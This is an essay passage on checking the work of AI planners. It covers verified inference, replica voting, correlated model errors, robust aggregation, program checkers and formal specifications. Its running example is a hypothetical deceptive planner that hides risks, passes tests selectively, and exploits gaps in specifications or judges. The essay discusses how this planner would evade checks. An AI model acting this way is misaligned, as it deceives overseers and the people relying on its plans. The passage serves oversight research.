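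Someone also has to decide how much deviation counts as noise. For one model, a widely used software library differed from the reference about as much as a deliberately degraded setup did. The researchers excluded the library from the honest group in their main analysis, but say users can decide whether to accept such differences. When they pooled data from different hardware for the same model, the average gap could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, but a score that gave more weight to rare, large gaps could.

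### Proving the computation

Replay requires the weights, so customers cannot use it to check a model whose weights are secret. A cryptographic proof removes this requirement. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives the statement that a provider should prove:

y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the answer, x is the prompt, and r is a random seed that the provider did not choose. The provider has already fixed the weights W with a public commitment. The statement closely resembles the one that a bidder proves in the 1987 method, except that the model's computation F replaces the rules for the next message.

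*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how a proof of this kind works. The prover turns the computation into equations and commits to the intermediate values. Much of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, where each result is a long sum. A procedure called sumcheck checks a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. Each time, the prover sends a small polynomial, and the verifier picks a random number that determines what the prover has to show next. For steps that are hard to write as sums and products, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

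These proofs used to be far too slow for ordinary use. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Solberg reports 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens in the same system. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the probability that a false claim passes is about 2^−103, or one in 10³¹.

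To get this exactness, Solberg replaced the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes the model slightly. The new version's top choice of token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. The proof covers only the new version, so users need separate evidence that this version performs well enough. Solberg's proofs also reveal information about the weights. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg describes, keeps the weights hidden and handles a model with 400 billion parameters, but by default each proof checks only one token. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to prove answers from secret models without changing how providers normally serve them, and reports no false rejections in about 3.8 million checks. Song has not yet shown that one version of the proof hides the private data.

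Other methods save time by checking less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that commits to a model's whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals the values along one path through the network. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a full run of the same model. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the prover commits to the values at the boundaries between 47 parts of a small model, then proves two fixed parts and five others drawn at random. This took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 for all 47. If the prover tampered with only one of the other 45 parts, the random draw would include that part one time in nine.

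### Faithful runs of a dishonest planner

Suppose a planning model has learned to hide weak ground from reviewers. Its provider commits to the weights, runs them as promised, and delivers a plan that overstates what the ground can carry. The proof passes verification because those weights did produce that plan. If an engineer at the company corrected the false figure, the corrected plan would fail verification.

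The specification defines the computation exactly, but it doesn't define honesty. PeerReview and verified inference both assume that the program is right and that the machine running it, or its owner, may cheat. When a planner is dishonest, the problem is the program itself, and the owner may be blameless. A more accurate proof that the machine ran the program correctly would not help, because the machine did run it correctly.

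Verified inference is still useful to people who worry about dishonest planners. If evaluators have tested one set of weights, a proof can assure them that later plans came from those weights and not a substitute. Fixing the seed also leaves the provider little choice among possible answers, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their method could help detect messages hidden in the choice of words. Xia and colleagues describe another kind of proof, which shows that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. These proofs make test results harder to fake, but a planner that behaves well only on the tests would still pass.

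To detect dishonesty by comparison, people would need a reference program that writes honest plans. A planner provides only plans, so anyone who had that program could use its plans instead. In PeerReview, a witness's copy of a storage node's program cannot replace the node, because the node provides disk space as well as answers.

An honest reference program would also produce different plans from other honest planners. For the same weak ground, one might propose a wider foundation and another might propose piles driven into firmer soil. A replay would mark one of them as faulty, and a tolerance for rounding errors would not help, because the plans differ by more than rounding. The comparison would need a rule for which differences matter to honesty, and under premise (3) no one can write that rule.

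## Using agreement among several systems as the standard

Without a reference program for honest plans, people could still ask several planners and compare their answers. Engineers have long protected important services this way, by running the same service on several machines, called replicas, and accepting the answer that enough of them give. The recipient needs no description of what the answer should be, which seems to get around premise (2).

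### How replicas outvote a faulty one

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, described a method fast enough for everyday use. Their replicated file service ran only 3% slower than a standard one without replicas. The method follows the 3f + 1 rule for withstanding f faulty replicas. With four replicas it works roughly as follows:

1. A client sends a request to one replica, the primary, which gives the request a number and passes it to the others.
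2. The replicas exchange messages until three of them have confirmed the same request under that number.
3. Each replica carries out the requests in numerical order and sends its result to the client.
4. The client accepts a result once two replicas have sent the same one.

Two matching results are enough because at most one replica is faulty, so at least one of the two came from a correct replica. In larger systems, which tolerate up to f faulty replicas, the client waits for f + 1 matching results.

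The numbering matters because the order of two requests that change the same file can affect its final contents. A faulty primary might try to give the same number to two different requests. But any two groups of three replicas out of four share at least two members, at most one of which is faulty. A correct replica will not confirm both requests, so the attempt fails.

Three replicas are not enough to tolerate one faulty replica. A faulty replica may never answer, so a group of three would have to proceed after two answers. The silent replica might be correct but slow, in which case one of the two that answered could be faulty, with no way to tell which. Four replicas can proceed after three answers, at least two of which come from correct replicas. In general, the group can wait for only n − f answers, and up to f of those may be faulty. Correct answers are sure to outnumber faulty ones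 only if n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

Comparing replicas' answers doesn't require a formal description of the service. A correct answer is whatever a single correct copy of the service would have returned. Castro and Liskov rely on two conditions instead. The replicas must be deterministic and start in the same state, so that correct ones always send identical results, and they must fail independently. To keep failures independent under attack, Castro and Liskov suggest that each replica run different code on a different operating system, with its own administrator and password.

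These conditions conflict. Identical programs give identical answers, but they also share every bug. If four copies of a planning model overestimate the strength of the ground by the same amount, the client receives four matching answers and accepts the false figure. The copies would probably also share any tendency to mislead, so all four would cheat, although the method allows for only one cheater. Different programs are less likely to share faults, but their correct answers may not match.

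### The specification that different programs need

*BASE* (Rodrigues, Castro and Liskov, 2001) describes a way to run different programs as replicas of one service. Its main example is a file service in which each replica can run a different operating system. All the systems follow NFS, a published standard for sharing files over a network, but NFS leaves some choices open. For example, each system can choose its own label for a file, and each uses its own clock to record when a file changed. A vote on the raw replies could therefore fail even if every replica was working properly.

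To make the replies match, the researchers had to write a common abstract specification, which fixes everything that a client can see. They then wrote a wrapper around each system to translate its behavior into the common form. The specification settles details such as these:

- **Labels.** A file's label consists of its position in a shared table and a counter that goes up whenever the position is reused.
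- **Directories.** Every replica lists a directory's contents in alphabetical order.
- **Full disks.** The service has a stated capacity, and a replica reports a full disk when the files reach it, however much space its own disk has left.
- **Times.** The primary proposes the time of each change, and the other replicas check that it is close to their own clocks and later than the previous one.

The wrappers and the code that converts stored files to the common form contained 1,105 semicolons (a rough count of program statements), compared with 17,735 in the related parts of Linux. They could be this short because the NFS standard had already defined most of the service's behavior.

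In a longer account of the work, Castro, Rodrigues and Liskov (2003) measured the slowdown with a test that imitates software development by copying, reading and compiling a collection of source code. When all four replicas ran Linux, the test took 428 seconds, 26% longer than on a single Linux machine. With a larger collection, the overhead was 28%. When the four replicas instead ran Linux, Solaris, OpenBSD and FreeBSD, one system each, the test took 1,662 seconds. That was 4% longer than OpenBSD alone and 391% longer than Linux alone.

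Linux was so fast partly because it replied before it had safely stored the changes, although the NFS standard requires storing them first. A vote compares only the answers, so it would not expose this shortcut, which leaves the reply unchanged. Similarly, a planner that has information about weak ground but omits it may give the same answer as one that lacks the information.

BASE therefore needs an exact description again once the replicas differ. Rodrigues and colleagues also warn that the approach becomes impractical when the programs behave very differently. In the worst case, the wrapper would have to contain the whole service, so they advise using programs with similar behavior. A wrapper for factory plans would have to translate a wide foundation and a set of piles into the same abstract plan, which again requires a rule for deciding which differences matter.

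The company can avoid much of this difficulty by asking narrower questions. "How many tonnes per square meter can this ground carry?" has one right answer, and the company can compare several planners' figures once it has agreed on a tolerance. A vote on a plan's factual premises could work without a description of what makes a plan good, as long as most of the planners don't make the same mistake.

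### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Suppose three programs each give a wrong result for 1% of inputs. If they fail independently, at least two of them fail on about 0.03% of inputs, so a majority vote fails about one-thirtieth as often as a single program. If they all fail on the same inputs, the vote fails on 1% of inputs, as often as a single program.

Engineers hoped that separately written programs would rarely fail together, so they developed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the finished versions vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an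 incoming missile. The students worked from the same requirements and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from the trusted program's. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

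To see how often independent programs would fail together, they used each program's own failure rate p:

- P₀, the chance that no program fails on a test, is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).
- P₁, the chance that exactly one fails, is the sum of 27 terms, each the chance that a particular program fails and the rest do not.
- The chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁.

If the programs failed independently, a million tests would produce about 126 joint failures. There were 1,255, roughly ten times as many. That is about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so chance cannot explain the difference. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

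Some of the shared faults were ordinary human oversights. If three points lie on a straight line, the angle at any one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and a program can check for this. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They don't blame the requirements, which an earlier project had already tested and corrected. They also caution that the experiment covered one small program, and that it shows voting is less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, not that voting is useless.

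*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. It used models from several companies and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many versions failed for the same reason. The requirements called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the language or the company did not eliminate these shared failures.

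Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single version failed 387 tests and a voting group of three failed 131. But one very bad version accounted for more than half of the single-version failures, and without it the average was about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that version. The worst groups of three failed 419 tests because two or more of their members made the same mistake.

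### Language models that agree when they are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models picking at random among the three wrong answers would match one third of the time. In a larger dataset with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

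Models from the same company tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this holds for planners, agreement among the best planners will be less informative than agreement among weaker ones.

A majority vote can do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, so the majority outvoted a correct model on many questions.

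Josef Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a method that selects one of several models' answers must fail when all of them are wrong. He gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted only 2.1%. Seventeen problems is a small number, but the gap suggests that comparing models two at a time can make a large group look safer than it is. Chen also proves that such pairwise figures cannot determine how often the whole group fails.

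A factory plan depends less on multiple-choice answers than on numerical estimates, such as what steel will cost next year. For these, a simple formula gives the value of asking more models. If N estimates are equally accurate on average and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, then averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

When ρ is 0, the result is N. When ρ is 1, the result is 1, so the extra estimates add nothing.

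*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three models' forecasts on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77. The three forecasts are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones by the formula. The paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, three people's forecasts are worth about 2.1 independent ones.

Asking one model repeatedly is even worse than asking several different models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities they could not look up, and the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91. Thirty such answers are worth 1.1 independent ones. The correlation between two different models was 0.59, so thirty different models would be worth only about 1.7 independent ones.

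A more varied group of systems may do better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies models that judge other models' answers, a job much like reviewing a plan. On one test, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 for a leading model and one whose weights are public. A company could therefore learn more from a mixed panel of reviewers than from several of the best models, although, according to the paper, more independent evidence doesn't always produce the most accurate vote.

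All these figures describe ordinary mistakes, but deceptive planners might deliberately agree on the same false number. Castro and Liskov's method tolerates faulty replicas that an adversary coordinates, but only if fewer than a third of all replicas are faulty. Engineers can make it plausible that file servers stay within that limit by giving them separate code, passwords and administrators. Different companies' planners also have separate administrators, but their shared errors suggest that their judgment is still not independent.

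### Honest behavior as a statistical pattern

A system can also use agreement without requiring answers to match. In federated learning, for example, users keep their training data to themselves. At each step, every participating computer, called a worker, uses its own data to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how to adjust the model. A central server averages the gradients and applies the result. One malicious worker can shift the average by any amount by sending large enough numbers.

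The server can't recalculate a worker's gradient without the worker's data, and honest gradients differ because the data differ. So researchers treat honest behavior as a statistical pattern. They assume honest gradients lie within some distance of each other and limit the influence of any gradient far from the rest. The simplest way to do this is to replace the average with the median, which a few extreme values barely change.

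The median works poorly when honest workers differ a lot. Suppose that of nine honest workers, five send 0 and four send 9. The correct average is 4, but the median is 0, so the four honest workers who sent 9 have no effect on the result.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proposed a remedy in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. The server sorts the workers randomly into small buckets, averages the numbers within each bucket, and applies a robust rule such as the median to the bucket averages. If the nine workers fall into buckets of (0, 0, 9), (0, 9, 9) and (0, 0, 9), the bucket averages are 3, 6 and 3. Their median is 3, much closer to the nine workers' average of 4.

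*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out two weaknesses of bucketing. An unlucky draw may put similar workers together. Buckets of (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 9) and (9, 9, 9) have averages that range from 0 to 9, just as the original numbers did. Bucketing can also make cheaters more powerful, because one cheater controls the average of its whole bucket. Two cheaters among nine workers are a minority, but if they fall into different buckets, they control two of the three averages, and so the median. The paper proposes replacing each worker's gradient with an average of the gradients nearest to it, which reduced the error more than bucketing did in the paper's experiments.

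No rule can remove the problem completely. Karimireddy and colleagues' bound on the remaining error includes the term 60cδζ², which does not shrink as training continues. The term grows with δ, the share of workers that cheat, and with ζ², which measures how much the honest workers differ. The constant c depends on the rule.

Some error of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose nine workers send 0 and one sends 10. If all ten are honest, the correct answer is their average, 1. If the tenth is cheating, the correct answer is the honest workers' average, 0. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any rule gives the same answer in both and is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

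The same argument works for any share δ of workers that send a distant value d while the rest send 0. The two possible averages are δd and 0, so the server's error is at least δd/2 in one of the cases. If all the workers are honest, their variance is ζ² = δ(1 − δ)d². Substituting this gives:

squared error ≥ δζ² / (4(1 − δ))

In the example, δ is 0.1 and ζ² is 9, which gives 0.25, the square of 0.5. The limit is zero only if there are no potential cheaters or the honest workers all agree.

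This kind of system needs a much less detailed written specification than premise (2) supposes. The server relies on an assumption about how widely honest gradients spread, rather than an exact description of one. As a result, some error remains that no amount of computing power can remove.

### Planners with many honest answers

Model training can tolerate a small error because a slightly wrong gradient still points in roughly the right direction. Plans tolerate less error, and averaging a wide foundation with a set of piles does not produce a foundation. The server's approach therefore makes sense only for the numbers inside a plan.

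Even there, variation among honest planners makes a dishonest one harder to detect. Suppose honest planners, working from different maps and soil reports, estimate that the ground can carry anywhere from 4 to 12 tonnes per square meter, and the true figure is 5. A dishonest planner can report 12 without standing out, and the 6,000-tonne building would then get a foundation of 500 square meters instead of the 1,200 it needs. A rule strict enough to reject 12 would also reject some honest planners.

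A rule that distrusts unusual answers can also reject the only correct one. Suppose ten planners study the site, and nine rely on the same regional map and report 30 tonnes per square meter. The tenth finds an old drilling record and correctly reports 5. The median and the majority answer are both 30. This is a realistic worry because language models share errors.

The company could instead treat any disagreement as a reason to investigate. One honest planner would then be enough to raise the alarm, much as one correct witness is enough in PeerReview. Dishonest planners could also raise false alarms, and the company would have to investigate each one. The method also fails if all ten planners rely on the same faulty map, because then none of them will disagree. But when a planner does object, the company can drill a test hole and measure the ground, and the result will not depend on how many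 planners were wrong.

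## Checking the answer instead of the conduct

The answers to some computations can be checked directly, however they were produced, just as digging a test hole shows whether a planner's figure for the ground is right. The checker needs neither a reference program nor a second opinion, and the check works however cleverly the other party cheats.

### Checking a product without multiplying

Suppose a company pays an untrusted data center to multiply two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Redoing the multiplication to check the answer would defeat the purpose of outsourcing it. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, found a check that takes much less computation.

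In a small example, the company sends A and B, and the data center returns C as their product (a semicolon starts a new row):

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51]

The last number in C should be 50. The company checks C as follows:

1. It tosses a coin for each column and writes down a list r of zeros and ones, say (1, 1).
2. It multiplies B by r, which gives (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15).
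3. It multiplies A by that result, which gives (1 × 11 + 2 × 15, 3 × 11 + 4 × 15) = (41, 93).
4. It multiplies C by r, which gives (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94).

If C were the true product, the last two results would be equal. They differ, so the company rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both results would have been (19, 43), and the company would have accepted C. The error is in the second column, so the company detects it only when the second coin comes up 1, which happens half the time.

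A wrong product passes the check at most half the time. Let D be the true product minus C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d. Suppose the company has tossed every coin except the one for d's column. In d's row, the two results then differ by some number s if the last coin is 0, and by s + d if it is 1. Those two numbers can't both be zero, so at least one outcome of the last toss exposes the error.

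After k rounds with fresh random choices, a wrong product passes with probability at most 2^−k. Twenty rounds bring that probability below one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while twenty rounds of checking take 60 million.

The bound holds for any wrong answer, even one the data center chose to be hard to detect, as long as the company tosses its coins after it receives C. A data center that knew r would be (1, 0) could put all its errors in the second column.

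### Program checkers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general definition in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Let f be the function that somebody wants to compute, P an untrusted program for it, and x the input. A program checker may toss coins and run P on x and on other inputs. It must meet two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts P's answer for x with probability at least 1 − 2^−k.
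- If P's answer for x is wrong, the checker rejects with probability at least 1 − 2^−k.

If P is right about x but wrong about some other input, the checker may accept or reject. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker's own work to take much less time than P's, so that the checker couldn't just compute f itself and compare.

A checker can work even when the answer comes with no evidence to inspect. Suppose P claims that two networks, G and H, have different shapes, meaning that no relabeling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks G or H by coin toss, shuffles the labels, and asks P whether the result has the same shape as G. If the shapes differ, a correct program answers yes exactly when the checker picked G. If they are the same, a shuffled G looks exactly like a shuffled H, so P's answer matches the pick only half the time. After k rounds, the checker accepts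 a false claim with probability at most 2^−k.

These checks weaken premise (2). The company's check is equally reliable whether the data center followed a textbook method, invented its own or guessed, so the company doesn't need to specify "honest behavior" in the sense of how the data center should work. It still needs an exact specification of the result, because it has to know that C should equal A × B, and a program checker is always designed for a particular function f.

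A test of results can also accept more than one answer, which avoids a difficulty with replays and votes. For the 6,000-tonne building, a test of whether the foundation is large enough for the ground would accept either 1,200 or 1,500 square meters.

### Outputs with an exact test and outputs without one

A planner that claims a theorem is true can write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step. A theorem may have many proofs, and the program accepts any valid one, regardless of who wrote it or why.

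A planner can also prove that its code meets a formal contract, which states what the code may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models from that year thousands of contracts and asked for code with a proof. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for writing verified code.

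The researchers also had to protect the test. A model could add a false assumption, from which every other claim follows, or weaken the contract until any program met it. Their software therefore rejected known tricks for bypassing the proof checker and stopped the models from editing the contracts.

Nobody can write such a checking program for a housing policy or a strategy for entering a new market. The results arrive years later and depend on much besides the plan, and nobody observes what would have happened without it. Two directors may even disagree about whether the strategy succeeded. According to *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), most of what a model produces has no automatic test, so a person or another model has to check it. Some parts of a strategy can be tested, such as whether the budget adds up, but a strategy can pass those tests and still fail.

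### Exact tests of the wrong thing

Even an exact test may leave out part of what people meant. Amster and colleagues give the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A verifier can prove that a program meets this specification even if the program ignores its input and returns an empty list, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

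Experts who verify whole systems face this problem on a larger scale. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) read and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs. Many had serious consequences, such as crashing servers, giving clients wrong results or invalidating the guarantees the proofs were supposed to provide.

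Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, pointed out on a system safety mailing list that these figures might mislead without the rest of the findings. The bugs were where the verified parts met everything else: in the specifications, auxiliary tools, and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to things like the network. The researchers found none in the verified protocols themselves, although they looked specifically for them and spent more than eight months on the work.

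A specification may guarantee too little or too much, according to MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper. One question in the notes is whether a system guarantees that it will carry out each request at most once. Suppose a payment server's reply gets lost and the customer's computer resends the request. Unless the specification rules out carrying it out again, a correctly verified server can charge the customer twice.

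### A proven handshake that still failed

The Wi-Fi weakness known as KRACK shows that an attack can succeed without breaking any proven property. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh encryption key. This "4-way handshake" was 14 years old when *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed how to attack it.

The phone encrypts each packet of data with the key and a packet number that it should never use twice with that key. The attack makes it repeat those numbers:

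1. The router sends the third message, and the phone installs the key and starts counting packets.
2. The attacker blocks the phone's fourth message, which would have confirmed this.
3. The router assumes that its message got lost and sends the third message again.
4. The phone installs the same key again and starts counting from the beginning.

The phone now encrypts new packets with masks it has already used. In a toy version, the key and packet number produce a mask of 7, and the phone adds this to a one-digit message and keeps only the last digit. It sends the message 4 as 1. Routine web traffic is often guessable, and an attacker who guesses this message can work out that the mask is 7. When the phone reuses the mask and sends a 9, the attacker subtracts 7 to get the message 2.

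The white paper version of *Key Reinstallation Attacks* reports that an attacker could replay, decrypt or forge packets, depending on the type of encryption. It also describes how an attacker could insert malicious content into web pages that had no encryption of their own.

Researchers had proved in 2005 that the handshake keeps the negotiated key secret, as Vanhoef (2017) explained in a talk to the Wi-Fi Alliance. That proof is still correct, because the attacker never learns the key. The encryption method also had a proof, but encryption of this kind is safe only if the packet numbers don't repeat. Neither proof covered the phone installing the same key twice.

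Once researchers knew about the attack, they built a formal model of the protocol in which the attacker can exploit repeated packet numbers. The model reproduces the attacks on the old version and supports a proof that the patched version resists them. But someone had to notice the gap first, and a capable dishonest planner might notice such a gap before its reviewers do.

### Specifications written by language models

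People could ask a language model to turn their plain description into a formal specification, which would save experts a lot of work. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verus-SpecGym* on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. They call a specification faithful if it accepts exactly what the plain description allows, so it can fail by accepting something the description rules out or by rejecting something it allows.

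One of their examples is a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, counting from zero, the first 20 is at position 1. A specification that requires only a 20 at the reported position is too weak, because it also accepts position 3. A specification that requires every number to be larger than the one before is too strict, because it rejects this list as invalid input.

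To find such errors, the researchers turned each specification into a program and ran it on test cases, an average of 234 per problem. Many cases came from "hacks", inputs that competitors had written to break each other's programs. The best model wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Two other leading models did so for 51.1% and 57.8%, and three open-source models for between 21.5% and 25.5%.

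GPT-5.3-Codex, a leading model, would have scored 77% if the researchers had checked only that its specifications accepted valid inputs and correct outputs. They also tested for weak specifications, which accept invalid inputs or incorrect outputs, and this lowered its score to 58%. The model still wrote correct programs for 153 of 187 problems it had specified incorrectly.

Describing a system that runs continuously appears to be harder. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write specifications in TLA+, a language for systems in which many things happen at once. A model checker, a program that explores every state the specified system can reach, then looked for violations of stated properties. The best model wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time, but its specification passed the model checker only 16% of the time. Many failures came from using names that didn't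 match the checker's settings, and supplying the names raised the best score to 26%. The leading models in this test dated from 2025, so newer ones may do better. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models with four ways of prompting. Only one of the four produced any specifications that passed, and it succeeded in 8.6% of runs.

Even these passes overstate the models' success, because a specification can pass while describing almost nothing. Three leading models together produced 30 passes in 300 attempts. Bisharat and colleagues found that nine of the 30 described systems that never left their starting state. For another nine, the checker confirmed only that values had the right type, such as being whole numbers. The remaining twelve are 4% of the attempts. A stricter test of whether the checked property was nontrivial left five passes, or 1.7%. That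 figure is probably too low, because the test could not handle twelve of the 30 passes and counted them as failures.

A specification can also look complete when one of its rules restricts nothing. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) had models write specifications for software that limits an AI agent's actions. They checked that each specification was valid code, that the proof failed when they removed its substance, and that it failed again when a model introduced a plausible mistake. One specification passed all three checks even though it had no suitable place to record the thing it was supposed to restrict. The model had left the nearest field blank, so the rule about that field was true because there was nothing for it to apply to, much as "every visitor signed in" is true on a day without visitors.

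### Who decides whether a specification matches

A computer can check whether a program meets a specification, but somebody still has to decide whether the specification matches what people meant. Agarwal and colleagues relied on test cases whose correct answers the competition had already settled. Amster and colleagues describe other benchmarks that compare a new specification with a trusted one. CLEVER, for example, requires a model to prove the two equivalent. This method is precise, but someone must already have written the correct specification, and nobody has done that for a planner.

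People can check specifications by reading them. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the programs that models had verified against their specifications, and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task.

Another model can also act as the judge. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 (26%) that their tests had shown to be wrong.

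Amster and colleagues think that a judge who has just read "sort a list" tends to interpret whatever comes next as sorting. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore uses two models. The first translates the specification into plain English without seeing the original request, and the second compares the translation with the request. In one case, the request was for a program that removes the first element of a list, but the translation described one that removes the last, so the mismatch was easy to see.

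They tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. It scored between 88% and 93%, where the score is the average of the share of good specifications accepted and the share of bad ones rejected. A single model that saw both the request and the specification scored between 80% and 84%, or between 83% and 89% when it received the same hints as the tool.

The tool helps less against a dishonest planner than these scores suggest. Most of the improvement came from accepting more good specifications. In Lean, the tool caught 88% of the bad ones, while the single model with hints caught 96%. A variant of the tool added almost nothing when the judge was a stronger model. The specifications were also small and their errors were planted, many as blatant as stating the opposite of the request.

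### From checking plans to checking specifications

This suggests the objection that exact tests only move the problem, since the company now has to worry about whether the specification is good instead of whether a plan is good.

Checking against a specification is still worthwhile when the specification is much simpler than the work it governs. "C must equal A × B" fits on one line and covers every product the data center will return. The company can study that line once, then check a million products by machine. The study of the three verified systems supports this. It found no bugs in the proven protocols, and the proofs narrowed the search for bugs to the specifications and the surrounding unverified code.

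A specification also doesn't have to list the ways of cheating. If an intruder could run arbitrary code inside a sorting program, they could make it return an unsorted list. A proof that the output is always sorted therefore rules out that intrusion too, even if whoever wrote the specification had never heard of that kind of attack.

People can examine a specification before the planner proposes anything, and test it on cases they understand, including plans they know to be bad. AlphaVerus, another system that Amster and colleagues describe, automates part of this by looking for a trivial program that meets the specification, such as the sorting program that always returns an empty list. If it finds one, the specification is too weak.

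These advantages largely disappear if the planner writes the specification itself. It could leave a gap on purpose and then prove, correctly, that its plan meets every requirement. A judge that misses 26% of wrong specifications would be a poor defense. If each wrong specification had that chance of passing, a planner that could test specifications on a copy of the judge would need about four attempts on average to find one that passes.

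Repetition wouldn't reduce this risk as it does in Freivalds' check, because a judge that has overlooked a missing condition will probably overlook it again. Each round of Freivalds' check uses new random bits that the data center cannot predict, which halves its chance of getting a wrong answer accepted.

The objection is strongest where the specification would be no simpler than the plan. To write an exact test of a business strategy, the directors would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, how to weigh next year's profits against the company's reputation, and which facts they would want to hear. This would take at least as much judgment as evaluating the strategy, and they would have to do it without a particular strategy in front of them.

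## Why standard proof systems cannot use human judgment

A company that can't write down what makes a plan good can still write down most of the evaluation and ask a person about the rest. For a chemical plant, a program could check that the budget adds up and that the deadlines fit together. Where it needed judgment, it would send an engineer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a safeguard is adequate. It would then combine the answers by a fixed rule and accept or reject the plan.

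The engineer is an oracle here, so nobody has to define what makes a safeguard adequate. The company still has to write down which questions to ask the engineer and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues assume the verifier has this description and leave open how to check tasks for which nobody can supply one.

A large plan might raise thousands of questions, more than the engineer has time to answer. The planner could predict her answers, run the evaluation itself and report that the plan passes. The company would then want a proof of this report that it could check with only a few real answers. Interactive proofs allow this kind of checking for computations without an oracle, but the standard ones need a formula for every step, including the steps that depend on the engineer. This is the most exact form of premise (2), that a verifier needs a long computation written out in full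 to check it with little work.

### Turning a formula into a polynomial

A person can check by hand that "x or y" is true in exactly three of the four possible cases, but a formula with 40 variables has about a trillion cases.

The standard method replaces logic with arithmetic, which complexity theorists call arithmetization:

- "not x" becomes 1 − x
- "x and y" becomes xy
- "x or y" becomes x + y − xy

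These expressions agree with the logic whenever x and y are 0 or 1, but they also have values at other numbers. The method uses arithmetic modulo a prime number (a finite field) to keep the numbers small. Modulo 7, the expression for "x or y" at (3, 5) is 3 + 5 − 15 = −7, which equals 0.

The statement "x = 3" has no meaning in logic, but using extra points like this one makes false claims easier to catch, as in Prio. Modulo 7, a wrong straight line differs from the right one at at least six of the seven points.

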